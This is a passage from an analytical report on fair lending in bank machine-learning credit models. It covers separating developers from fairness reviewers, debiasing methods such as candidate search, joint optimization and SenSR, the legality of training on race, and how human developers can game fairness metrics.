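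Interviews are a reasonable way to learn about work that banks rarely discuss in public, but these participants may not be representative. People who agree to an interview about fairness, on the recommendation of someone they know, probably care more about it than their colleagues do. Vendors have products to sell, and bank lawyers have reasons to be careful about what they say. The sample leaves out smaller institutions and state regulators. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so some banks may test less now than participants described.

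The paper attributes most statements to the people who made them, so readers can see how much support each finding has. It cites five participants, three of them engineers, for the finding that only the second line holds demographic data. Three engineers confirmed that developers couldn't see the test results either. These numbers are small, but the researchers didn't ask everyone the same questions, so participants who aren't cited for a finding didn't necessarily disagree with it.

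Participants who had worked with the wall disliked it. A lawyer who had also worked for a third party said it meant having "two complete new model teams", one on each side. Another lawyer said the first line would ideally test for bias while building the model. The engineer who left a job partly over the practice had wanted data scientists to build fairness into models from the start. The second line saw this engineer as part of the business and took a very long time even to accept that they should talk.

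Another engineer tried to improve the tests with the fair lending team and found its staff defensive. The engineer thought the bank's legal position was the cause. A bank that maintains it already does everything the law requires will find it awkward to adopt a better method, because the change might look like an admission that the old one fell short. That would make the separation between developers and reviewers hard to remove even if most people inside the bank disliked it.

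Black and colleagues think the separation may have been plausible when models were smaller and developers could easily produce new versions. That seems right, because if a traditional scorecard with fifteen inputs fails, the developer has only so many things to try. Machine-learning models at banks may have dozens or hundreds of inputs, combined in ways that are hard to trace, so a developer has little chance of finding the cause of a failure without more information. According to participants, regulators have generally accepted the separation, which gives a cautious bank another reason to keep it.

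### Who runs the tests

Full separation makes it clear who is responsible for the verdict and makes it easy for the bank to show that developers didn't use race. Its drawbacks are the ones the engineers complained about.

The main alternative is to split the work within the first line, with designated people testing the model once the team has finished it. One participant thought lenders were "all kind of landing" on this arrangement, although Black and colleagues describe the change as slow. It requires much less explanation because the testers already know the business and can ask the developer directly.

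Separating developers from fairness reviewers protects the first version of a model better than later ones. When the team freezes a model before anyone tests it, the bank can show that race data had no influence on it. If the model fails and the same developers rework it after seeing the results, the bank can no longer show this for the second version. A bank that separates the roles has to decide in advance who will do the rework and what they may know. One institution lets developers estimate disparities while they build a model, but limits how often.

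Lenders can also bring in outside testers, such as a law firm, a consultancy or a software vendor. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored a fintech lender and described its methods in three reports, including how it searched for less discriminatory models. Outside testers don't belong to the business whose model they are testing, and they may have more expertise than the lender's own staff. But they start out knowing less about the model than anyone at the lender, so the developer has even more to explain. The lender must also still decide whether to show developers the whole report or only the verdict.

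Many banks buy models instead of building them. The separation is then between the bank and the vendor, and the bank's own staff may not be able to see how the model works. ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, found in its annual survey that 88% of responding institutions outsourced some part of developing or running their models. Only 2% said vendors did very well or extremely well at describing the parts of a model that customers can't inspect.

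In its 2026 framework, FinRegLab recommends that banks ask vendors how they test for fair lending and what results they got. Vendors may not answer fully, and banks have been reluctant to leave over such problems. In the ProSight survey, 96% of respondents hadn't ended any vendor relationships over model risk failings in the past three years. The bank remains responsible for complying with the law, so a small bank that relies on a vendor's test needs at least enough information to judge whether the test was good.

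### Testing late or early

FinRegLab set out the arguments about when to apply debiasing methods in its 2023 report, after discussions with more than 75 experts from lenders, technology companies, advocacy groups and research institutions. JPMorgan Chase helped fund the project. At the time, lenders that used machine learning had become more willing to let fair lending teams apply these methods to a finished model, but they still barred business units from using them before the model was finished.

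Late testing fits the way banks have long worked, and it keeps demographic data away from developers who might misuse it. It also gives a more reliable result, because the team tests the model that the bank intends to launch. Each test of a draft creates another record of a disparity that the bank may have to explain, and the self-test privilege probably doesn't protect those records.

The main reason to test early is to avoid wasted work. If developers reduce disparities while building a model, it is less likely to fail fair lending review. Where validation comes before that review, early testing also makes the bank less likely to have to validate the model twice. FinRegLab adds that developers with demographic data would need internal controls that define how they may use it and detect any other use. Some participants suggested that independent validation could be one of those controls.

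These arguments conflate two decisions: who holds the data, which matters for misuse, and when the test happens, which matters for waste. A bank can have its fair lending team test a draft before validation and still keep the data in the second line. Many banks already let validators comment on a half-built model, so this would extend an existing practice. The drawback is that fair lending staff would spend time on drafts the developer later abandons.

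Early testing by developers could help small firms the most. A small lender may struggle to hire and keep enough technical staff for both its business unit and its fair lending unit. FinRegLab notes that developers at such firms sometimes help with compliance work and get limited access to demographic data for that purpose. If the two units are strictly separated, the fair lending unit may have nobody who can test the model properly, let alone repair it. Letting a developer run the tests, with a validator or an outside firm checking them, is probably better than having no competent tests.

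Some firms, especially smaller ones, don't test until the model is already in use. This avoids delaying the launch but can harm applicants in the meantime. If the card model has an AIR of 0.75 and the lender finds out six months later, it has already turned down six months of applicants, some of whom a fairer model would have approved. The lender also has to defend those decisions, whereas an earlier test would have found the problem while the model was still a draft.

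There is little evidence about small lenders. Black and colleagues didn't interview any, and FinRegLab mentions them only briefly, without saying how many test late or share staff.

### What separation costs in time and staff

There appears to be no published figure for how much time or money a bank loses by separating development from fair lending review. The available surveys cover model work in general:

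- McKinsey's *Scaling analytics across financial services* puts the time from idea to deployment at 15 to 18 months, based on a 2022 survey of model risk executives at 27 North American banks. It lists late involvement of legal and compliance staff among the problems, along with a long list of others, such as too little automation and awkward controls on access to data.
- RMA's *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) found a median of two model developers for every validator at 53 financial firms. Among the top challenges in validating AI and machine-learning models, 53% named fairness.
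- ProSight found that banks of all sizes lacked the model risk staff they wanted. Among the barriers to doing more validation, 69% of respondents named cost and 55% named a shortage of talent.

The McKinsey figure is the least informative about separation because it covers all kinds of models, most of which never go to a fair lending team. McKinsey also sells advice on speeding up this process, which it says could cut the time in half. Even if late compliance work causes some of the delay, that could happen whether or not a bank separates its model developers from its fairness reviewers.

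At the median ratio that RMA reports, a bank with 20 developers has about 10 validators. If separation required a second complete modeling team, as one participant told Black and colleagues, the bank would need up to 20 more people. The real number should be much lower, since a fair lending team can skip models that don't affect consumers and can test a model without rebuilding it. But a fair lending team that has to search for better versions of a model by itself needs people who can build models, and banks say they can't find them.

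ProSight also asked about models already in use. More than two-thirds of respondents said periodic reviews sometimes trigger a new validation, and 40% said a severe enough finding would make them stop using the model until it was fixed. These answers show that repeat validation is normal at banks and that validators are already short of time, though neither answer is specific to fairness.

### An illustration of what late failures cost

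The order of the steps matters. Suppose building the card model takes 12 weeks, validation takes 6, and the full disparity test takes 3. A model that passes both checks the first time is ready after 21 weeks.

Suppose the model fails the disparity test twice before it passes. If the test comes after validation, each failure adds 11 weeks: 2 to change the model, 6 to validate it again and 3 to repeat the test. The total is 21 + 2 × 11 = 43 weeks. If developers instead use a quick check to find both problems before validation, each failure might add 3 weeks: 2 to change the model and 1 to rerun the check. The total is 21 + 2 × 3 = 27 weeks.

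The separation between developers and reviewers accounts for only part of the 16-week difference. The fair lending team could run its full test before validation and still keep the results to itself. Each failure would then add 5 weeks, 2 for the change and 3 for the repeated test.

| When the bank finds failures | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full test after validation | 21 weeks | 32 weeks | 43 weeks |
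| Full test before validation, by the fair lending team | 21 weeks | 26 weeks | 31 weeks |
| Quick check by developers before validation, full test later | 21 weeks | 24 weeks | 27 weeks |

Moving the test ahead of validation saves 12 of the 16 weeks without showing the developers anything, so most of the delay in this example comes from the order of the steps.

A developer who can't see the results will probably need more attempts, which is a second drawback of the wall that the table leaves out. If a developer would fail once with the results and three times without them, hiding them adds 22 weeks (54 instead of 32) when the full test comes after validation, and 10 weeks (36 instead of 26) when it comes before. A bank that insists on hiding results therefore has more reason than others to test early.

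The result depends on the assumptions. If validators need only 2 weeks to review a changed model, each late failure adds 7 weeks, and the total for two failures drops from 43 weeks to 35. Validators can also reject a model that has already passed the disparity test, and the fair lending team must then test the new version. If every rejection sends the model back through both checks, starting with the 3-week test saves time unless validators reject models more than twice as often as the fair lending team does.

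A bank could replace these figures with its own with fairly little effort. For each model, it would need to record when each check started and ended, how often reviewers sent the model back and why, and what the developer knew when starting the rework. If the bank then gave developers the results for some models and withheld them for others, it could compare the number of attempts in the two groups.

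## Searching for a fairer model with limited access to demographic data

Once the card model has failed with an AIR of 0.75, somebody at the bank has to look for a version that narrows the gap between groups and still predicts default well. The methods differ in how much they use people's race, and at what stage. In the simplest, staff review the list of inputs and remove the doubtful ones. In the most demanding, a training program repeatedly uses the race of every past borrower while fitting the model. "Race" here nearly always means a BISG estimate, so errors in the estimates carry over into the search.

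### Reviewing inputs and dropping them one at a time

Staff can do much of an input review without demographic data by asking how each input relates to repaying debt. Some inputs deserve suspicion even though they predict default well. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which knowing whether an applicant used a Mac or a PC helped predict default, but the type of computer also correlates with social and economic traits that can stand in for race. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives the example of an applicant's number of joint bank accounts, which can suggest marital status.

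Ordinary credit history is harder to judge. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which the Federal Reserve found that credit scores affect groups differently but concluded that, under its own definition of a proxy, credit characteristics don't act as proxies for race. A reviewer who followed that reasoning would approve nearly every input in the card model.

Input review raises few worries about disparate treatment, and a wall between developers and reviewers barely affects it, but it doesn't do enough to remove disparities. Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, tested the approach in *The Input Fallacy* (2022), which used real mortgage data to simulate a lender that prices loans with machine learning. Gillis concluded that removing race and the inputs most correlated with it doesn't reliably remove the disparities, because the remaining inputs together carry much of the same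 information. The simulation covered loan prices, so it doesn't show what would happen to the card model's approval rates, but the same reasoning applies to any model with many overlapping inputs.

In drop-one analysis, a developer removes one input, retrains the model, records the new AUC, and restores the input before repeating the process with the next one. Someone with demographic data calculates the AIR of each version. The bank then looks for an input whose removal raises the AIR substantially but lowers the AUC only slightly. Under full separation, developers can train the versions and the fair lending team can test them.

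Most of the people who described their search methods to Black and colleagues named drop-one analysis as the main one. A former regulator said companies usually do little beyond it, and an engineer called it an old method that no longer works.

Removing one input at a time works badly because inputs overlap. Suppose the card model uses both the share of available credit that people use on all their cards and the share they use on store cards. If a developer drops either one, the retrained model relies more on the other, and the AIR stays near 0.75. Only a test that removed both would reveal the effect. A model with 300 inputs has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three, so nobody can test them all by hand.

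Regulators have long accepted drop-one analysis, which doesn't use race to train the model. But a bank that drops an input because of its effect on Black applicants has still changed the model because of race. The same legal objection applies to the more elaborate methods, though banks usually treat them as different in kind.

### Training many candidates and choosing among them

Instead of repairing one model, a bank can build a large number of them and pick the fairest that predicts well enough. Developers vary the inputs, the settings of the training algorithm or simply its random starting point. They need no demographic data for this. Someone then discards the candidates that predict too poorly and chooses from the rest:

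maximize AIR(model), subject to AUC(model) ≥ AUC(champion) − tolerance

A few of the people Black and colleagues interviewed worked this way, with thousands of candidate models and a tolerance of 1% to 2%. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) also lists one to two percentage points among the thresholds that lenders commonly use. At one firm, the legal and compliance staff approved the method because it used demographic data only to measure models that developers had already trained.

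*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how many candidate models are enough when a developer repeats the same random training procedure. Returns diminish quickly. After 60 models, the chance that the next one will be the best so far is only 1 in 61, since each of the 61 is equally likely to be the best. Any improvement also tends to be small by then.

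Hays and colleagues recommend stopping the search when the expected improvement from one more model is worth less than the model costs. If a bank valued each percentage-point reduction in the approval gap at $10,000, and training and testing a candidate cost $50, it would stop once the expected gain fell below 0.005 points. The bank can't know the expected gain, so they derived an upper limit on it that holds with high probability and the bank can recalculate after every model. The bank could show this limit to a court or its own compliance staff as evidence that it searched hard enough.

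To test the idea, they trained three common types of model on two sets of census records and on federal mortgage data. For each combination, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample. The gap in selection rates often differed by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy nearly always differed by less than 5%. After about 60 models, training another reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were tiny before the tenth model. Narrowing the gap usually required little loss of accuracy. The main exception was one type of model, the random forest, on the mortgage data, where choosing the fairest model could lower accuracy by about 5%.

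A bank would probably see a smaller spread. It may have a million records and far richer credit histories, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to differ less from one another. Rerunning the same procedure on the card model might therefore not find a much fairer one. Changing the inputs and settings as well, as the firms in the interviews did, produces a wider range of candidates. The winning candidate may also owe its score partly to luck on the test data, as with any method that chooses by test score.

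Blind training works well in a bank that separates model developers from fairness reviewers, because the developers can hand over a batch of 200 models and learn only which one the fair lending team chose. It is also easier to defend than training on race data, because that data did not influence any of the candidate models. The bank still chooses a model for its effect on racial groups, which a critic could object to, but this is true of every search for a less discriminatory alternative.

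### Building the disparity into the training

Ordinary training adjusts a model to make its prediction errors as small as possible. In joint optimization, the training program reduces a combination of prediction error and group disparity. Zhou and colleagues give a version of the formula:

minimize Σ L(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) + λ × (approval rate of group 1 − approval rate of group 0)²

L is the loss, which measures how far the prediction ŷᵢ for borrower i was from the actual outcome yᵢ. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the disparity counts, and a λ of zero gives ordinary training.

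Suppose training could end at any of three versions of the card model. The table shows each version's combined score at different weights, using invented losses averaged over borrowers. The lowest score in each column is best.

| Version | Approval rates (Black / white) | AIR | Loss | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% / 40% | 0.75 | 0.300 | **0.3000** | 0.3100 | 0.3300 |
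| B | 34% / 40% | 0.85 | 0.302 | 0.3020 | **0.3056** | 0.3128 |
| C | 38% / 40% | 0.95 | 0.308 | 0.3080 | 0.3084 | **0.3092** |

At λ = 1, version B scores 0.302 + 1 × 0.06² = 0.3056. A bank can repeat the training with different weights to get a range of models, from the most accurate to the fairest, and then choose one. Real training programs often use the gap between the groups' average scores instead of the gap between their approval rates, because small adjustments to a model change its scores smoothly, whereas an approval rate changes only when someone crosses the cut-off.

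A bank can also impose a firm limit, such as requiring the protected group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. Either way, the program has to recalculate the disparity repeatedly during training. Weber and colleagues point out that developers who are separated from the fairness reviewers can't run such a program, because the second line keeps even the fairness requirement secret from them.

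Adversarial debiasing reaches a similar result with two models. One predicts default. The other, the "adversary", estimates each borrower's race from the first model's scores. The training program adjusts the adversary to estimate race as well as it can, and adjusts the default model to predict well while making the adversary's estimates bad:

minimize (default model's loss) − λ × (adversary's loss)

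If even a well-trained adversary can't tell Black from white borrowers by their scores, the scores carry little information about race. An engineer told Black and colleagues that the firm had moved to a related adversarial method and found it "way more impactful than the old drop-one analysis". The adversary needs each past borrower's race throughout training, so under full separation only the fair lending team could run the training.

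Banks hesitate to use either method because race data directly shapes the model, even though the finished model doesn't take race as an input. They could also try reweighting, which counts some past borrowers more heavily than others during training. A common version gives less weight to members of the disadvantaged group who defaulted. Someone with demographic data has to set the weights, but developers could train the model without seeing that data. Zhou and colleagues warn that reweighting is open to abuse and may well be illegal.

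### Training on a measure of who is similar

Weber and colleagues recommend a method from earlier research. They say its stages match the separation between developers and reviewers well. The method is based on individual fairness, the idea that a model should treat similar people similarly. The risk department decides what "similar" means, the developers train the model, and the risk department then tests it.

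To define similarity, the risk department fits a simple model that predicts race from the lending model's inputs. The coefficients of that model form a direction, v. Moving an applicant's inputs along v makes the applicant look more like a member of one race and less like a member of the other. The department then measures the distance between two applicants in a way that ignores any difference along v:

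d(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ (I − P) (x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the applicants' inputs, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a difference unchanged, and P keeps only the part of a difference that lies along v. If v = (0.6, 0.8), two applicants whose inputs differ by (0.6, 0.8) are at distance 0, so the model should score them alike. Two applicants whose inputs differ by (0.8, −0.6) are at distance 1 because none of that difference lies along v.

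The developers receive the distance measure and use it in an algorithm called Sensitive Subspace Robustness, or SenSR. During training, for each real borrower, the program looks for an imaginary one who is almost identical by this measure but for whom the model predicts badly. It then adjusts the model to predict well for the imaginary borrowers too. Formally, it minimizes the worst average loss over all sets of borrowers that lie within a small distance of the real data.

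Weber and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment in which researchers used census records to predict whether people had high incomes. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. The gaps measure how much error rates differ between groups, with 0 as the ideal. Spouse consistency is the share of people whose prediction stays the same when only their recorded family relationship changes, for example from "wife" to "husband".

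| Method | Balanced accuracy | Gender gap | Race gap | Spouse consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 0.179 | 0.089 | 0.848 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.807 |
| SenSR, similarity from v | 78.9% | 0.068 | 0.055 | 0.934 |
| SenSR, similarity learned from pairs | 79.4% | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.966 |

In the last row, the researchers learned the distance measure from pairs of people, treating two people as comparable if they had the same outcome but different races. This version cut the gender gap by almost two-thirds and the race gap by half, but it lowered balanced accuracy by 3.5 points, which is more than lenders usually accept. The experiment is also weak evidence about lending, because its data is decades old, the task was to predict income, and the researchers measured error rates, while banks mostly look at approval rates. One of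 SenSR's developers also co-wrote the paper that recommends it to banks.

Weber and colleagues write that the distance measure doesn't explicitly expose protected attributes, but they don't discuss what a developer could infer from it. A developer who has the matrix I − P can recover v, apart from its sign, by simple algebra. The developer can then multiply v by each applicant's inputs to rank applicants by how likely the risk department's model considers them to belong to one race. A bank that adopted SenSR to keep race data from developers would therefore give them a rough tool for estimating race. If the measure covered race, sex and other traits together, the developer would find it harder to separate them but could still learn something about them.

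SenSR's defenders can answer a charge of disparate treatment by saying that the developers trained the model without seeing anyone's race. A critic could reply that the distance measure came from race data and had the same purpose as a penalty on disparity.

### How the methods compare on credit data

The best public comparison is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), an experiment that FinRegLab ran with Stanford researchers. The team trained several models to predict default on credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 that represented consumers across the United States. Seven technology companies analyzed the models, and the team asked them to propose fairer alternatives. The team added some methods of its own and tested all the alternatives on data not used to build them.

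For the main models, two companies recommended dropping the inputs most closely tied to the disparities. This worked poorly for XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. The better of the two recommendations reduced disparities but made the model much less accurate, and the worse one lowered accuracy without making the model fairer. Reweighting changed almost nothing, possibly because the company that proposed it supplied only four different weights.

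Three more automated methods did much better. One used joint optimization, and another combined it with adversarial debiasing. The third searched over combinations of inputs and settings without using demographic data and left comparing the candidates until afterwards. The automated methods typically raised the AIR by about 10 percentage points and lowered the AUC by about 2.5. The best XGBoost alternatives had an AIR of about 0.8 and an AUC of 0.85.

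Blattner and colleagues also give the change in approval rates for the fairest model that each automated method produced, at a cut-off of 20%. The AIRs in this table follow from those rates:

| XGBoost model | Minority approvals | Non-minority approvals | AIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting models | about 56% | about 78% | 0.72 |
| Fairest, one method | 66% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Fairest, another method | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
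| Fairest, remaining method | 76% | 86% | 0.88 |

The last row looks best, but that method also approved many more people overall. Loosening a cut-off can raise the AIR without any change to the model, so part of this gain may have come from easier approval. The middle result is more convincing because non-minority approvals didn't change. Even there, the rate of mistaken approvals among minority applicants rose by 8 points while the rate of mistaken rejections fell by 9. A loan that somebody can't repay harms the borrower as well as the bank. (For the last method the paper reports a 23-point fall in mistaken rejections from a starting rate of about 20%, which can't be right.)

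For a bank that separates developers from fairness reviewers, the most useful finding is that the search without demographic data performed broadly as well as the methods that used race in training. No method was best on every model and every measure of fairness. These results suggest that a bank can get much of the benefit of modern methods without giving its developers access to data on race. But this is one result from one data set, and the companies started from slightly different models, so a modest advantage from training on race could have gone unnoticed.

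The experiment was somewhat unfair to the older methods. The credit bureau had hidden the names of many inputs, so the companies couldn't use their knowledge of lending to decide what to drop. They also dropped several inputs at once rather than testing them one at a time. A separate test examined more directly whether tools could identify the inputs behind a disparity. The three weakest tools included two versions of drop-one analysis. On average, the single inputs these three picked beat randomly chosen ones only 19% of the time, as measured by the AIR. However, the drop-one versions altered extreme values without retraining the model, so a bank that retrained each time might do better.

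The better tools found the right inputs. When the researchers evened out the distribution of one such input between the groups, the AIR rose by 17 points on average. But dropping the inputs that companies had identified still produced poor models. An input that contributes to a disparity often also contains information about default, and an automated search can keep that information while changing how the model uses it. So a developer who learned why the card model failed might still be unable to fix it by removing the inputs responsible.

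These figures also make the card example look optimistic. Its alternative gained 10 points of AIR and lost only 0.2 points of AUC. At the rate Blattner and colleagues found, the same gain would lower the AUC from 0.800 to about 0.775, and a bank with a tolerance of one or two points would reject the alternative. The bank could still accept a smaller improvement, perhaps to an AIR of 0.80. The models in the experiment hadn't been repeatedly refined as a bank's models are, so a bank's own trade-off could be better or worse.

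### Whether the gains last and who gets them

A model that is fairer on last year's applicants might not be fairer on next year's. Blattner and colleagues tested this with a second data set that had more minority applicants (30% instead of 20%) and a wider gap in default rates between the groups (15 points instead of 10). All the models became less accurate and less fair, but the alternatives kept most of their advantage. Running the search again on the new data changed the AUC by less than one point and the AIR by less than five points.

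This is fairly reassuring about a change in who applies, but less so about a recession, which would also change the relationship between the inputs and default. The researchers made the second data set by sampling more heavily from some kinds of borrowers, which doesn't reproduce the effects of mass layoffs.

They also tried withholding demographic information from the new data. The companies could still find good alternatives, and matching the same level of fairness lowered AUC by only another 1 to 2 points. But the companies had used race estimates in the original search, and for the new data they relied on a prediction of who belonged to a minority. The result shows that rough estimates of race can be nearly as useful as better ones, which is good news for banks that depend on BISG. It doesn't show that developers behind a full wall, who have no estimates of race, could do the same.

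A search can also help one group at another's expense, just as reworking a model by hand can. The experiment divided people only into minority and non-minority, so it wouldn't have shown whether a model helped Hispanic applicants but hurt Asian ones. An engineer told Black and colleagues that fair lending work has to cover a "2 by 7 matrix" of groups, and participants found it very hard to reduce all the gaps at once. In joint optimization, a bank could add one penalty per group but would then have to choose a weight for each.

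The same thing can happen within a group. Weber and colleagues give an example in which Black and white applicants each fall into two types, which differ in something like neighborhood. A model approves 80% of Black applicants of the first type and 20% of the second, compared with 60% and 40% of white applicants. If the types are equally common, both races have a 50% approval rate and the AIR is a perfect 1. But Black applicants of the second type are still approved half as often as white applicants of that type. In the census experiment, adversarial debiasing narrowed the overall gender gap but lowered spouse consistency from 0.848 to 0.807, meaning that predictions depended more on whether a woman was married.

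Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, argue that lenders and regulators focus too much on approval rates and too little on whether a model predicts equally well for each group. Credit scores predict default less well for minority applicants, partly because their credit files contain less information. A bank could raise the card model's AIR to 1 by approving more Black applicants without getting better at predicting which of them would repay. That would do little for the creditworthy applicants whom the model misjudges. A search could aim for equal accuracy instead, but it would need data on repayment as well as race, and lenders don't know whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

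### Whether training on race is disparate treatment

Zhou and colleagues, who worked in model risk, state flatly that using a protected attribute to train a model in consumer banking is illegal. They cite no court decision for this. Black and colleagues disagree that the law keeps demographic data out of model development altogether, but they found that many firms follow that view. FinRegLab also found that lenders hesitated to use some debiasing methods without more certainty from regulators.

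The main argument for allowing such training is that the finished model doesn't use race as an input. Two applicants with identical credit files get the same score whether they are Black or white. Giving each race its own cut-off, by contrast, would require the lender to look up an applicant's race before deciding. A lender searching for a less discriminatory alternative must also check how each model affects different groups, so considering race during design can't always be unlawful.

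Employment law offers some support for looking for a fairer model before launch. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done best. But the Court also wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A bank that improves a model before launch is in a similar position because it has not yet used the model to score any applicants.

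Opponents can answer that the bank set out to change the racial makeup of its approvals, and that some people will lose out as a result. With joint optimization, the bank writes down a number, λ, for how much accuracy it will give up to narrow a racial gap. A rejected white applicant could cite that number as evidence of intent. The CFPB's new comment about neutral criteria designed to advantage a group makes this risk harder to dismiss.

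The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, has added to the caution. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* interprets the law more permissively. It argues that the rules on disparate impact and on "narrow tailoring", which limits how institutions may pursue even a legitimate goal, have the same practical effect: a lender may pursue the goal if it picks the less discriminatory means. This argument concerns the choice of a model's variables and would have to be extended to cover training on race.

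Legal scholars disagree about the use of race in algorithms. Caro and colleagues cite Pauline Kim, who thinks race-aware algorithms could make decisions fairer, and Sonja Starr, who argues that the explicitly racial algorithms used in law and medicine are illegal. Starr's argument applies most strongly to models that take race as an input, and no lender here proposes one.

The case for allowing race in training seems stronger than the case against it for mortgages, where disparate impact law clearly applies and gives lenders a reason to look for fairer models. It is weaker for credit cards now that the CFPB denies that the federal credit law covers disparate impact. Until a court rules on a debiased lending model, a cautious bank can reasonably prefer to train candidate models without using race and choose among them afterwards.

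That preference is less logical than it seems. At one firm in the interviews, the developers tried a change, measured the demographic disparity, and used the result as a "reward" to guide what they tried next. After enough rounds, this becomes a slow form of joint optimization, since information about race determines where the search goes. The firm's lawyers accepted it because it kept race out of the training itself. A court might agree, but the difference from joint optimization would then be more procedural than substantive.

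### What the separation prevents and what it moves

Each method needs demographic data at a different point, so a full wall affects them differently:

| Method | When someone needs demographic data | Effect of full separation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input review | Before training, if at all | Almost none |
| Drop-one analysis | When testing each retrained version | Developers train, the fair lending team tests |
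| One batch of blind candidates | When choosing at the end | Developers train, the fair lending team chooses |
| Search in rounds | After every round | Each round has to wait for the fair lending team |
| Joint optimization and adversarial debiasing | Throughout training | Developers can't do it, though the fair lending team could |
| SenSR | Before training and at the final test | The work divides well, but developers get a rough way to estimate race |

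The separation therefore doesn't strictly rule out any method for the bank as a whole. A bank loses joint optimization and adversarial debiasing entirely only if its lawyers also forbid the fair lending team from training models on race. That ban is a separate policy, which a bank could keep even if it let developers see every test result.

The fair lending team would still need more than permission to take over a method. Cen, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, note that straightforward ways of finding an alternative require the trained model, much of its training data, or both. The team would also need computing power and model builders, whom banks already struggle to hire. A bank that bought its model from a vendor may not have the training data.

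The separation keeps developers from using some of the best-known fairness algorithms, as Weber and colleagues said. But the FinRegLab experiment suggests that a bank may not lose much by this if its developers train a large batch of candidate models and its fair lending team chooses well among them. Banks that rely on drop-one analysis lose a good deal more, and the separation isn't the reason, because it doesn't stop them from training more models.

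Separating developers from fairness reviewers is most harmful when the search for a fairer model runs in rounds, because each round has to wait for a review. If the fair lending team takes a week to check each set of candidate models, 20 rounds take 20 weeks, while a program that returned the disparity automatically could finish them in a day or so. A bank that wants the faster search has to let some information about disparities reach the developers, and then has to worry about what they could do with it.

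## Preventing developers from gaming the fairness tests

A lending model can score better on a fairness test than it should because someone gamed the test, either by choosing a flattering way to run it or by adjusting the model until it passed. A developer may also have picked the best of several versions in good faith, without realizing that its score was partly luck. This second problem is a kind of overfitting, in which a choice fits the quirks of one dataset and works less well on new applicants.

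*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term "discrimination hacking" for both deliberate cheating on fairness tests and honest mistakes, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. A reviewer who sees only the final score usually can't tell cheating from an honest mistake, and the harm to rejected applicants is the same. The two need different remedies, because hiding results from developers might stop cheating, but honest developers mostly need a better test.

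### A favorable metric, cut-off or sample

Suppose a lender approves 90% of Black applicants and 95% of white applicants. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.95, which almost any reviewer would accept. But the lender rejects Black applicants twice as often, at 10% compared with 5%. Both figures are correct, and a developer who wants the model to pass will report the AIR. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for the number of applicants and approvals in each group and calculating the other metrics from those counts.

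*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to game a fairness test. In one, a company reports the metrics that its model passes and leaves out the ones it fails. In the other, it keeps the same metric but changes which traits, such as age or sex, the analysis includes until the result looks good. The paper discusses COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica called the score biased against Black defendants, and the score's maker, Northpointe, defended it using a different metric. The paper doesn't accuse either side of bad faith, and the dispute shows how easily people settle on the metric that supports their view.

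Someone can also test a model at a looser cut-off than the business will use. The card model in an earlier example had an AIR of 0.75 at a strict cut-off and 0.82 at a looser one. The 80% rule makes this more tempting because it gives developers a number to aim for. Watkins and Chen (2024) object in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that popular fairness software has built in the rule, even though it isn't the legal test. If the software passes any model that scores at least 0.80, a developer has little reason to improve one that scores 0.81.

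The choice of sample can also change the result of a fairness test. A tester could leave out applicants whose race is hard to estimate, or count only those who passed a fraud check. Geography can have a large effect. Black, Gillis and Hall trained four types of model on mortgage records from the county that includes Boston, then tested them on a more rural area nearby. With logistic regression, a traditional scoring method, the gap between men's and women's approval rates grew from 8.7 percentage points to 30.6. The random forest looked fairest in the city, with a gap of 1.0 point, but another type of model was fairest outside it. A lender operating in both places could truthfully report only the city figures.

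Developers can also manipulate the explanations of a model's decisions. *X-Hacking* (2025) describes searching through many plausible models for one that is accurate enough and produces the desired explanation. Fair lending reviewers often ask which inputs matter most, so a developer could keep retraining the card model until the software ranked a suspicious input near the bottom.

### Good treatment of one subgroup that hides bad treatment of another

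The subgroup example from Weber and colleagues, in which equal averages hid unequal treatment, also includes interest rates. The type 1 Black applicants live in wealthy Black neighborhoods, and the white applicants of each type are similar to the Black ones except for race:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Simple average | Average over approved applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black applicants: approval rate | 80% | 20% | 50% | |
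| White applicants: approval rate | 60% | 40% | 50% | |
| Black applicants: interest rate | 10% | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| White applicants: interest rate | 25% | 15% | 20% | 21% |

If the two types are equally common, the overall AIR is 1, but the AIR is 1.33 (80 / 60) within type 1 and 0.50 (20 / 40) within type 2.

The last column, which isn't in the original example, makes the problem worse. A test of interest rates normally uses only the loans a bank made. If 100 Black applicants of each type apply, 80 get a loan at 10% and 20 get one at 30%, so Black borrowers pay (80 × 10 + 20 × 30) / 100 = 14% on average. White borrowers pay 21%. The test would make the bank appear to favor Black customers, because it leaves out most of the people the bank treats badly, who never got a loan.

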